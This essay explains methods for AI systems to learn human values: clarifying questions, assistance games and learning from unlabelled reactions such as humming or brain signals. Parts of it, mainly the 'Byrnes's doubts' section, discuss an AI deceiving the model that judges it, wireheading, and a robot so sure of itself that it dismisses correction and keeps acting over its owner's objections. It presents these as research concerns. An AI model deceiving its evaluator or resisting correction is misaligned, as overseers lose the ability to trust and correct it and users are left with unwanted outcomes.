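A perfect causal analysis of the penalty would not help either, because getting caught does cause the penalty. The overseers can state that they object to lies whether or not they detect them. That statement would not affect a learner that only tries to avoid penalties, but it is useful to one that treats penalties as evidence of what its overseers want, because it explains both the 60 penalties and the 40 unpunished lies.

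## What interaction adds to observation

A learner that treats smiles and penalties as evidence can choose what further evidence to gather. It can set up situations in which its rival explanations predict different reactions, or ask the person. How much this helps depends on which tests it chooses and whether the true explanation is among those it is testing.

### One test against endless watching

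Suppose the tea robot considers only two explanations of its owner's smile, the tea and the company, and thinks them equally likely. If the two always come together, both explanations give a smile the same probability, say 90%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the tea explanation after a smile is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5.

A thousand more evenings would leave it at 0.5.

One evening the robot leaves the tea and goes. A smile is now 90% likely if tea is what matters and 10% likely if company is. If the owner smiles, the probability of the tea explanation rises to

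(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If she doesn't smile, it falls to 0.1. A second smile on another such evening would take it from 0.9 to almost 0.99.

We can measure the value of the test in *bits*. When one of two explanations has probability p, the remaining uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The robot's uncertainty is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at either 90% or 10%. It ends up at 0.47 bits whatever the owner does, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits, compared with zero from another ordinary evening.

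### Choosing what to ask

Asking about a robot's own latest behaviour did little for Tien and colleagues, so the choice of questions clearly matters. The standard rule generalises the tea calculation. Let w stand for the unknown weights that a person gives to various features, and q for her answer to a question. The learner asks the question with the largest expected gain:

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)].

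The first term is the present uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty after an answer. Asking the owner to choose between an evening with both tea and talk and one with neither would gain nothing, because both explanations predict the same choice. Asking her to choose between tea alone and talk alone would gain 0.53 bits if her answers were as reliable as her smiles.

The rule relies on the learner's current beliefs, which may be wrong. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a user who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug gets to a person. The robot may wrongly conclude that this distance doesn't matter, and if it is sure of this, it will expect to learn little by asking. If the tea robot were already 99% sure that tea was the cause, it would expect to gain only about 0.025 bits from the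 test that was worth 0.53 bits.

The method estimates which features the demonstrations neglected and discards what the robot had inferred about them. The expected-gain rule then steers the robot's questions towards those features, and the robot tells the person to focus on them when she answers. In simulations with few questions, discarding the earlier inferences gave results up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In a user study, discarding them and telling people what to focus on each improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The method assumes that people can ignore the other features when told to, so it will misinterpret the answers of anyone who can't.

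Information can also be useless. Suppose the tea robot only has time either to bring tea or to talk, and earns 1 point for providing what its owner cares about. It can expect 0.5 points without a test and 0.9 with one, so a test is worthwhile if the penalty for running it is less than 0.4 points. If the robot has time for both, it will earn the point anyway, and the 0.53 bits of information from the test wouldn't raise its score.

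*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this reasoning into a method for language models called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act after each, and subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer it. It asks the question only if doing so comes out better than acting at once.

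In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of familiar kinds of user and 56% of those of new kinds. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a bad answer afterwards, because acting and waiting for a correction was often just as informative. Ordinary reasoning models weighed these options poorly, and generally asked for fewer clarifications when they had more time to think. The users in all these experiments were language models, which don't get tired of questions as people do.

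### Changing the task

People also reveal their values by what they do, and a learner can change the situation in which they act. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies how much this helps. In the paper's model, a person's reward function θ* covers things like health, money and morality, and is the same in every task. Each task adds a reward R that the learner knows, such as points for parking a car, and the person does whatever is best for θ* + R.

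Behaviour in one task cannot identify θ*, because infinitely many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find out everything about θ* except a harmless constant added to every reward.

The proof uses binary search. Suppose a situation is worth between −1 and 1 to a person, and its true value is 0.3. The learner lets her stay in it or leave for a reference situation worth 0. She stays, so the value is at least 0. The learner then attaches a penalty of 0.5 to staying, and she leaves, so the value is at most 0.5. With a penalty of 0.25 she stays, so the value is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each choice halves the range, and seven choices are enough to estimate the value to within 0.01. One demonstration can cover every situation at once, so the number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε grows only with log(1/ε), however many situations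 there are. A slightly more complicated version changes only the environment and needs no bonuses or penalties.

Amin and colleagues call the free choice of tasks a strong assumption. The proof also requires the person to choose perfectly. A single mistake would permanently confine this search to the wrong half of the range.

They therefore considered a learner that must take tasks as they come. It proposes a course of action, and the person corrects it only when the proposal is worse than her own best choice by more than ε. The learner keeps a region of possible reward functions and acts on the one at the centre, so each correction lets it cut away about half of the region. With d unknown weights, it makes at most

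2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also proved that some mistakes are unavoidable in the worst case, in a number that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

This second guarantee limits the number of mistakes, but the robot may still not learn what its owner values. If every task combines tea with company, the robot will soon stop making mistakes without knowing which of the two its owner likes. The bound also counts every mistake larger than ε equally, however much harm it does. A learner that can change the bonuses but not the environment falls between the two cases. It can identify the weights only if the available options vary in every direction, so it can't do so in a house where tea and company always occur together.

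### Asking which features mattered

Asking people what mattered to them may be quicker. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people compare mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. Besides choosing a mushroom, some participants said which features they preferred and described the ones that mattered to their choice.

The learner treats the features that a person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. Suppose she prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The learner swaps the values of the second feature and adds a comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). If she mentions one feature out of six and the mushrooms differ on all of them, her answer yields 31 extra comparisons. The method needed fewer answers than ordinary comparisons to learn accurate rewards,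 and its advantage was greatest when few features mattered.

People may leave a feature out because they forgot it or thought it too obvious to mention. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only values that appeared in the pair. If neither mushroom was poisonous, the learner doesn't infer from a person's silence about poison that poison is fine, but it does if one was mildly poisonous and the person didn't think to say so. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. This would fail for someone who likes tea and likes milk but can't stand milk in her tea.

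In a study with 36 people, those who described the important features did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than those who only made comparisons. But with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The experimenters also gave participants the reward functions to work from, so the study showed that people can explain a scoring rule they have just learned, which is probably easier than explaining what they care about.

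### Reflective dialogue

A person may not have settled what she thinks before someone asks. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system meant to help users work out their views. It shows the user a few varied examples of a machine's behaviour, and she explains what is right or wrong with each. A language model guesses which features she is using and suggests others for her to consider. After she responds, the system shows her the example for which its judgement is least certain. The language model then judges new cases using the whole conversation as context.

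In the first study, 21 people watched a figure collect apples and rubbish among neighbouring orchards and decided whether it was behaving respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The comparison system used examples and explanations in the same way but had no reflective dialogue.

| Method | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
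|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One small neural network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

The scores in the respect study give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue used only four examples per person in that study and six in the car study. It was most useful where people disagreed. Participants used 12 features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. They agreed more about the cars, where 30 plain labels worked better than a conversation. The system ran on GPT-3.5, so its scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

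The comparison is flawed because everyone went through the dialogue before labelling the test cases, and several people said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Some of the nine-point advantage may therefore come from the dialogue bringing people's later labels closer to what they had discussed. Blair and colleagues see the change as people working out what they value, which is plausible but hard to distinguish from people adopting the system's suggestions.

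### Assistance games

So far the learner has done the asking and the person has merely reacted. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the two as partners in a game. Such a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, consists of

⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of situations, and A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next situation after both have acted. Θ is a set of possible values for a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. P₀ is the probability of each starting situation and θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) at every step. Together they try to maximise the expected total,

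E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ],

where γ makes later rewards count for less.

The robot should help satisfy the human's wants without adopting them as its own. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want her to have coffee but not want any itself.

The definition doesn't mention teaching, but good players teach. In an example from the paper, a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples and the robot expects her to do what is best for her at that moment, the robot will infer only that θ is below 0.5. It will then act on the average, 0.25, and make only staples.

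| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 at first and gains about 4 in the end. Her best plan is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. Asking is worthwhile for the same reason, since a robot that uses one evening for a test can do better on all later evenings.

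A person who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason not to do what is best for her at that moment, which conflicts with an assumption of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, robots learned better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from expert demonstrations. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited other good places. However, the theory's best pair of strategies assumes that the person and the robot can agree in advance on what their actions will mean, which they usually can't.

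### From paperclips to Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for everything the human might want. Earlier work had considered fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ with a game set in Minecraft, where players build with blocks. The human and the assistant build a house together, but only the human can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

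A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it tried early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero's uses these predictions to compare plans.

The assistant also needs a realistic model of the human to train with. Assistants did worst when they trained with simulated humans who had learned only to maximise reward. The better models imitated the recorded play of five people and added some planning. An assistant trained with one of these models reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself. Sixteen real people then rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained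 to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They liked how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

This is a large technical advance, but a house plan is a much easier target than a person's values. The plan was complete and fixed, and the participants had it in front of them. The simulator also had the plan, so it could give the network the correct answer after each training game, whereas nobody can look up a person's values to do the same.

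Some newer systems describe goals in ordinary language, as REVOIR does. The system in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also lets the goals change during the conversation. Someone might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add that it must contain no dairy. A language model proposes possible goals, drops those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest. In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the system matched or outperformed assistants that kept only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method finds the best strategy.

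### Explanations the learner has not thought of

A test can distinguish only between explanations that the learner considers. Suppose the tea robot's owner is polite and smiles 90% of the time whatever it does, but the robot considers only two explanations for her smiles: she wants tea, or she wants company. If it brings her tea and then leaves the room on five evenings, and she smiles each time, it will be 99.998% sure that she wants tea.

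The robot would do better to alternate, with tea alone on one evening and company alone on the next. The smiles would cancel out and leave its belief near 50%. Under either of its explanations, two smiles in a row have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.81 under politeness. After three such pairs, the probabilities are about 0.0007 and 0.53. A robot that checked how well its best explanation predicted the evidence would notice that neither explanation fit well, but it would still have to think of politeness as an alternative.

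Thinking of the right explanation may be harder than ranking candidate explanations. Ma and colleagues tested their ranking method separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates always included the correct answer, the method picked it every time. When a language model had to generate the candidates, the method was right only 33% of the time. The test was small and did not involve real users, but it suggests that better ranking alone won't help much.

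A robot shouldn't run some tests, such as disconnecting a fire alarm to find out how much its owner values it. REVOIR subtracts a penalty for each test, but this prevents harmful experiments only if the robot already knows what its owner would count as harm, which is part of what it is trying to learn. The robot's designers therefore have to forbid some experiments in advance.

If the robot instead asks her what she would want in a fire, she has to predict her reaction to something that has never happened to her. The shoppers who rated a chatbot before and after learning more showed that people misjudge even ordinary purchases. In the reflective dialogue study, some people changed their definition of respect after seeing a few unexpected examples, so their earlier answers to an abstract question would have been a poor guide to their later judgements.

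A machine can also help without inferring a goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a programming assistant that fills in the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. A household robot built on this principle might boil the kettle and let the owner decide what to do with the water. With this approach, the robot doesn't need to ask her many of the questions it otherwise would, but the approach is less useful when the robot has to decide for her, as it might in a fire.

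### Byrnes's doubts

Byrnes doubts that assistance games are a step forward on the problems he expects from brain-like AGI, although he isn't certain of this.

One of his worries resembles the symbol grounding problem, because such a machine would learn a model of the world in which nothing is labelled as a person or her values. An assistance game takes the list of possible values, Θ, as given. Stating goals in words partly addresses the worry, because a language model already has a usable representation of what "no dairy" means. This helps less with a word like "respect", which participants in the dialogue study understood in many different ways.

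He also worries about wireheading. In theory, assistance games avoid it, provided that the robot accounts for its own influence on the signals it sees, which Everitt and Hutter's chess program does not do. But in practice, some program has to calculate the reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for chatbots, a second language model could judge whether the user's task was complete. The chatbot would then have less reason to deceive the user, but it might learn to deceive the judge.

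Another objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that a robot has less reason to accept correction as it becomes surer of what people want. If the tea robot were 99% sure that its owner wants tea, and it brought tea alone and she did not smile, it would still be 92% sure. The test could not change what the robot does next, so it would not be worth even slight trouble, and the robot would dismiss her displeasure as noise. This is harmless if the robot is right, but if she was only ever being polite, it will keep bringing tea over her objections.

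The best reply is that a sensible robot should never be so sure, because the right explanation may not be on its list. The system that Ma and colleagues built can add new goals at any point in a conversation, which helps if the right ones are among them. Designers could also add a rule that the robot must always stop when told to, but its obedience would then come from the rule rather than from the assistance game.

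Byrnes also suspects that the most powerful learning algorithms won't be compatible with assistance games. AssistanceZero is some evidence against this, since it extends one of the strongest reinforcement learning systems of the past decade. But it learned to guess goals from thousands of games in which the simulator supplied the correct goal, and a machine that learned from experience as people do wouldn't be given that information.

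Finally, he questions whether a superintelligent machine would be safe if it learned what a particular person wants to do right now and then wanted the same thing. The coffee example answers part of this objection, because the robot in an assistance game serves the person's wants without sharing them, and θ can include her long-term interests as well as her immediate wishes. The rest of the objection stands, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with a robot whose only aim is the human's reward. Their theory describes how such a robot should behave, but solving the game doesn't show engineers how to give a powerful machine that aim.

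## Feedback whose meaning the learner must discover

The robots described so far had to work out why a person smiled, but their designers had told them that a smile was a good sign. Sometimes nobody can tell the learner which reactions are good signs. A smart speaker's owner may have her own way of grumbling, and the user of a prosthetic arm produces brain signals that nobody has labelled as pleased or displeased. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* and proved that a learner can discover which reactions mean success if certain assumptions about the reactions hold.

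### A hidden reward between action and reaction

In each round, the learner observes a context x, chooses one of K actions a, and receives feedback y, such as a gesture, a sound or a brain recording. Xie and colleagues assume that a hidden reward r lies behind the feedback. It is 1 if the action succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the causal graph is

x → r ← a and r → y.

The context x and the action a therefore affect the feedback y only through the hidden reward r. This assumption, called *conditional independence*, means that someone who already knows r could not predict y any better by also learning x and a.

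Suppose the tea robot can now make ten drinks, and which one its owner wants depends on the weather. She hums when the drink is right and clicks her tongue when it is wrong. If she hums the same way for cocoa on a cold evening as for lemonade on a hot afternoon, the assumption holds. It fails if she also hums whenever there are guests, because the context then affects her feedback directly.

The learner needs some assumption of this kind. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) consider feedback that merely repeats the context and the action. Such feedback gives the learner no new information, so the same observations would also fit if every reward were reversed.

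### Comparison with a bad policy

The learner has to find a policy π, which chooses the actions, and a decoder ψ, which gives each piece of feedback a number between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the hidden reward. Let V(π) be the policy's true average reward and V(π, ψ) the average number that the decoder gives to the resulting feedback. It would be useless to maximise V(π, ψ) alone, because a decoder that gave every sound a 1 would achieve the maximum with any policy. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the decoded value of a policy that they know to be bad, such as choosing at random:

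L(π, ψ) = V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ).

Let ψ₁ be the decoder's average output after a success and ψ₀ its average output after a failure. Conditional independence makes these two averages the same for every policy. Since the policy succeeds in a fraction V(π) of rounds,

V(π, ψ) = V(π)ψ₁ + [1 − V(π)]ψ₀ = ψ₀ + V(π)(ψ₁ − ψ₀).

Subtracting the same expression for the bad policy cancels the lone ψ₀ and leaves

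L(π, ψ) = [V(π) − V(π_bad)] × (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The first factor is the policy's true advantage over the bad policy, and the second is the quality of the decoder. The learner can't observe either factor, but it can estimate their product from its records. If the robot's policy succeeds 70% of the time, random choice succeeds 10%, and the decoder averages 0.8 for successes and 0.3 for failures, the product is (0.7 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.3. A decoder that treats all sounds alike has a quality of zero, so the product is zero.

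### How the meaning can come out backwards

Two negative numbers also have a positive product. A robot that mistook clicks for approval would have a decoder quality of −1, and it would serve the wrong drink every time, for a true value of 0. With a perfect decoder or a perfectly reversed one, the scores are as follows:

| Situation | Correct solution | Reversed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ten actions, one of them right | (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 | (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 |
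| Two actions, one of them right | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 |
| Ten actions, nine of them right | (1 − 0.9) × 1 = 0.1 | (0 − 0.9) × (−1) = 0.9 |

With ten drinks, the correct solution scores much higher than the reversed one. With two drinks, the scores are equal, so no amount of data will show whether the owner hums from pleasure or annoyance. Xie and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the correct solution scores higher than V(π_bad) by a margin η. This is enough because the reversed solution never scores higher than V(π_bad).

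The bottom row extends their example and is the most worrying case. A robot might have ten possible actions, nine that its owner finds acceptable and one that makes her scream. If the robot acts at random, she screams in one round out of ten. A learner that assumes success is rare will take the scream for success and frighten her as often as it can. Many real situations are like this, because most things a household robot could do are harmless and a few are dreadful.

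The learner relies on more than rarity. In another example from the 2021 paper, a correct action produces a picture of one particular digit, and a wrong action produces any of the other nine digits with equal probability. When the learner chooses at random among ten actions, all ten digits appear equally often, so it could not identify the digit that signals success just by sorting the pictures into groups. It can if it also records contexts and actions, because that digit is the only one that a policy could produce every time.

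### The E2G algorithm

Xie and colleagues turned the objective into an algorithm called E2G, short for Explore-Exploit Ground learning:

1. The learner acts at random for an initial period and records each context, action and reaction.
2. It finds the policy and decoder that together maximise L on these records.
3. It follows that policy for a number of rounds, takes one more random action, adds the result to its records, and returns to step 2.

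Random actions let the learner evaluate policies that it has never followed. To estimate how well a policy would have done, the learner uses only the rounds where the random action matched the policy's choice, and multiplies their contribution by K, the number of possible actions, to make up for the missing rounds. The learner follows its policy for periods that grow with the square root of the number of random actions it has taken so far.

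The initial period lasts 2K²/η² rounds, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of actions and η is the margin. With ten actions and a margin of 0.8, the largest possible when one action is right, it lasts about 313 rounds. With a margin of 0.1 it lasts 20,000 rounds, and with no margin it never ends.

*Regret* is the total reward that a learner loses compared with the best available policy. After T rounds, and again ignoring logarithms, E2G's regret is at most of the order of

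K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / Δ + 2K²/η²,

where Δ is the quality of the best decoder. The average loss per round therefore shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so the learner needs about eight times as many rounds to halve it.

In the main experiment, the learner saw a handwritten digit and guessed which digit it was. It then saw a handwritten 1 if the guess was right or a handwritten 0 if it was wrong, but nobody told it what these meant. After training on 60,000 random guesses, it identified an average of 82.2% of digits correctly over 16 runs. A similar learner that was told whether each guess was right reached 85.6%, and one that received the correct answer every time reached 90.6%.

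The loss of accuracy is small, but the learner needed help to get the sign right. Training often moved towards the reversed solution, so the experimenters restarted runs that scored poorly and reversed any decoder that rated more than half of the random guesses as correct. This correction works only because they knew that random guesses are usually wrong.

### Feedback that reveals the action

Conditional independence is often unrealistic. Suppose a person thinks of a number and a screen shows a machine's guess. A scan of her brain will reflect both the number she sees and whether she judges it right or wrong, so the graph needs an arrow from the guess, a, to the scan, y.

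An example adapted from the 2022 paper shows how badly the original method can fail. A person thinks of a number from 1 to 10, and the machine shows its guess on a screen. The feedback is the guessed number if the guess is wrong and the next number if it is right, with 1 following 10. A machine that always guesses correctly and one that guesses at random both receive all ten numbers equally often, so the perfect policy scores zero with any decoder. A machine that always shows 1 makes the feedback predictable, because it receives a 1 in nine rounds out of ten. With a decoder that counts 1 as approval, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it guesses correctly in only one round out of ten.

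The 2022 method treats each action separately. For one action at a time, it fits a function f that predicts the reward from the context and a decoder ψ that estimates the reward from the feedback. It chooses the pair that maximises the size of their covariance,

E[f ψ] − E[f] E[ψ].

The method assumes that for a given action and reward, the feedback does not depend on the context, so only the reward can make f and ψ vary together. If an action is right in 10% of contexts and both functions are perfect, their covariance is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09. If both are reversed, it is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09, so covariance cannot distinguish the two cases. The designers therefore have to know, for each action, whether it usually succeeds or usually fails under some baseline policy.

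Xie and colleagues tested this on 271 classification datasets, with feedback that contained both the action and the reward:

| Method | Accuracy, all 271 datasets | Accuracy, the 83 with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| 2021 method | 15.7% | 11.9% |
| 2022 method | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Learner that sees the reward | 58.0% | 58.4% |

The old method did worse than a learner that always gave the same answer. The new one needed a lot of data to come close to a learner that had access to the reward. In a simulated version of the brain experiment with three numbers, the new method was right 89.1% of the time with 1% noise in the signal and 64.3% of the time with 10% noise. The old method stayed at about a third, which is chance. The simulator drew on real brain scans, but no live person took part.

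### People who express themselves differently

Different people can also mean different things by the same reaction. Online services usually take a click as a sign of satisfaction, but in a 2018 study of news readers, people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) assume that each person has her own way of expressing satisfaction but uses it for all content. In the graph, an arrow now runs to the feedback from the context, which includes the person, but not from the action. The robot can now learn from an owner who hums in front of guests, as long as it knows the guests are there and she still reacts differently to good and bad drinks. If she hums at every drink out of politeness, the robot can't learn from her humming which ones she likes.

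Their method infers the action from the reaction it caused. Suppose a service picks one of ten pictures at random and a user would like only one of them. When she reacts with pleasure, the probability that she saw that picture rises from 10% to 100%. When she ignores the picture, the probability for each of the other nine rises only from 10% to about 11%. The learner infers that she was not indifferent if her reaction more than doubles the probability of the picture she actually saw. This rule is valid if she would ignore more than half of randomly chosen pictures and her reactions always distinguish interest from indifference.

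Strong reactions can also be negative, however. In data from a real service, an early version of the learner that recognised only success and failure sometimes maximised clearly negative feedback, the same mistake as the robot that made its owner scream. Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third state, so that users could be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. To distinguish satisfied users from dissatisfied ones, the learner needs at least one signal that its designers know to be negative, such as Facebook's angry reaction. It still has to discover what the other signals mean.

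In a simulation based on Facebook posts from five news organisations, this learner served all five groups of readers about equally well, while a learner that maximised comments increased dissatisfaction in three of them. The simulated readers reacted according to probabilities the experimenters had set, so the test could not show how real readers would respond.

The most realistic test used Windows Spotlight, a Microsoft service that recommends images. Compared with the company's hand-designed reward, the three-state learner changed clicks by +6.7% (95% interval −0.1% to +15.2%), likes by +2.9% (−1.5% to +5.4%) and dislikes by +7.2% (−24.9% to +27.4%). All three intervals include zero, so they do not support the claim in Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* that the learner outperformed the hand-designed reward. A caption in the paper itself more accurately calls the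 two equivalent, which is still a respectable result for a learner without access to the hand-designed reward. The two-state learner increased dislikes by 33.7%. Nobody could measure users' hidden satisfaction, so these figures cannot confirm that the learner inferred it correctly.

Under the doubling rule, when an estimated probability is close to the threshold, a tiny error can change the inferred reward from 0 to 1. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this jump with a gradual increase. If the probabilities are accurate, the resulting estimate never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action, so a learner that maximises the estimate still finds the best policy. This method gave the first regret guarantee for personal feedback, again of order T^(2/3).

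They tested it on a harder version of the digit experiment. A correct guess produced the digit after the one in the original picture, and a wrong guess produced the digit before it, so a 5 meant "right" if the original was a 4 and "wrong" if it was a 6. The learner reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the jump, a small difference given that results varied by about four points between runs. In a second experiment, the learner chose between answers to 20,000 questions and received written replies instead of ratings. It learned to choose good answers more often, but a language model instructed to sound satisfied or unsatisfied wrote the replies, and real users are seldom that clear.

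All of these learners act once and then get a reaction. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several steps with one reaction at the end, as in a conversation where the user responds only to the final answer. Regret grows faster, at T^(3/4), so halving the average loss takes about 16 times as many rounds. In a three-step simulation, the learner's average reward approached 0.7, close to the best possible 0.729, although the feedback had the opposite meaning in 30% of episodes. In two-turn restaurant and cinema bookings, the average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

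In the longer task, feedback can also fail to show how good or bad an outcome is compared with others. This happens when a conversation reaches a point where every remaining action leads to the same reward, for example because the chatbot can only say that it doesn't know. Nothing the learner does then affects the reactions, so Zhang and colleagues require the designers to supply the outcome's value themselves.

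### Brain signals as feedback

When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains tend to produce a characteristic electrical response called an *error-related potential*. Electrodes on the scalp can record it, so a robot could in principle learn from it without interrupting anyone.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used brain recordings from twelve people to train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. A program estimated the probability p that a recording contained an error-related potential. At each step, the arm received α(0.5 − p) in addition to its ordinary reward, which depended only on success and collisions. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without brain signals, 37% with α = 0.3, and 14% with α = 0.5. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points.

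*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that used recordings from the same twelve people. For most of them, the program classified between 70% and 90% of the recordings correctly. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with brain signals, in 54% with a detailed reward designed by hand, and in none with a reward based only on success and collisions. Kim's master's thesis on this experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports the best results at the highest weight tested, 0.7. The best weight therefore seems to depend on details such as the length of training and the formula for the reward.

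The experimenters replayed recordings of the twelve people watching another robot. The results show that a noisy signal of this kind can speed up learning, but not how people would react to this arm, which none of the twelve watched.

Older studies did test people live. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) detected error-related potentials in seven people with a balanced accuracy (which weights errors and correct actions equally) of 91%. This was enough for a simulated robot to learn to recognise the people's gestures and match each one to the right action. They then tested the approach on a real robot. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), the decoder's average accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 74.3% across three experiments, but it did no better than chance for one participant in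 one experiment.

Averages can hide such people. According to a 2022 review, *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, one study tested seven people but reported results only for the five whose signals were clear enough to guide learning. Another study, with twelve people, trained robots in simulation with 70% accuracy.

In the 2025 experiments, the decoder first learned from recordings that researchers had labelled as responses to errors or to correct actions. Interaction-grounded learning is meant to work without such labels. Xie and colleagues suggested in 2021 that it might help patients who are conscious but cannot move or speak, and so cannot say what their brain signals mean. But if the machine guesses only between "yes" and "no", and each is right half the time, the correct and reversed interpretations of the signals score the same, and the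 patient has no other way to point out the mistake. Having the machine guess among many letters or pictures would be safer.

Brain signals also don't fit the original causal graph well. Xie and colleagues note that successive EEG signals are correlated, which violates conditional independence, though researchers can adjust statistically for some of this correlation. An error-related potential is also not the same as disapproval. The twelve people in the recordings had watched a robot behave unexpectedly, and unexpected behavior can be welcome. Other researchers have tried gestures and facial expressions as feedback, but a decoder for smiles would have to distinguish polite smiles from those that show approval.

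### What the learner recovers

Within a single task, a learner can discover the meaning of an unlabelled reaction if its designers know that random actions usually fail, or know at least one reaction to be negative. The learner then has roughly the information it would get from a user pressing a button marked "good" or "bad". This is useful when there is no button, but it is much less than learning a person's values.

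Mathematically, the hidden reward can be any two-state variable that depends on the context and the action and shows up in the feedback, even if the person doesn't care about it. Suppose the owner laughs whenever the robot drops a cup, and only one of its ten actions makes it drop one. Her laughter fits the model as well as her pleasure at a good cup of tea does, so the robot would learn to drop cups.

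Knowing whether feedback is positive or negative doesn't solve the problem either. A perfect decoder would have recognised that the shoppers who later regretted their purchases were sincerely satisfied at the time, and a chatbot that maximised that satisfaction would still have sold them the same things. The robot also can't tell from a hum whether its owner wanted the cocoa for its warmth, for its sugar or as a reason to sit down.

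The decoder may be more useful in a new task than the policy the robot learned with it. If the owner hums for the same reason in the garden as in the kitchen, the robot can already recognise success there from her humming, but it still has to learn what she wants done with the roses.

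## Carrying learned values to new situations

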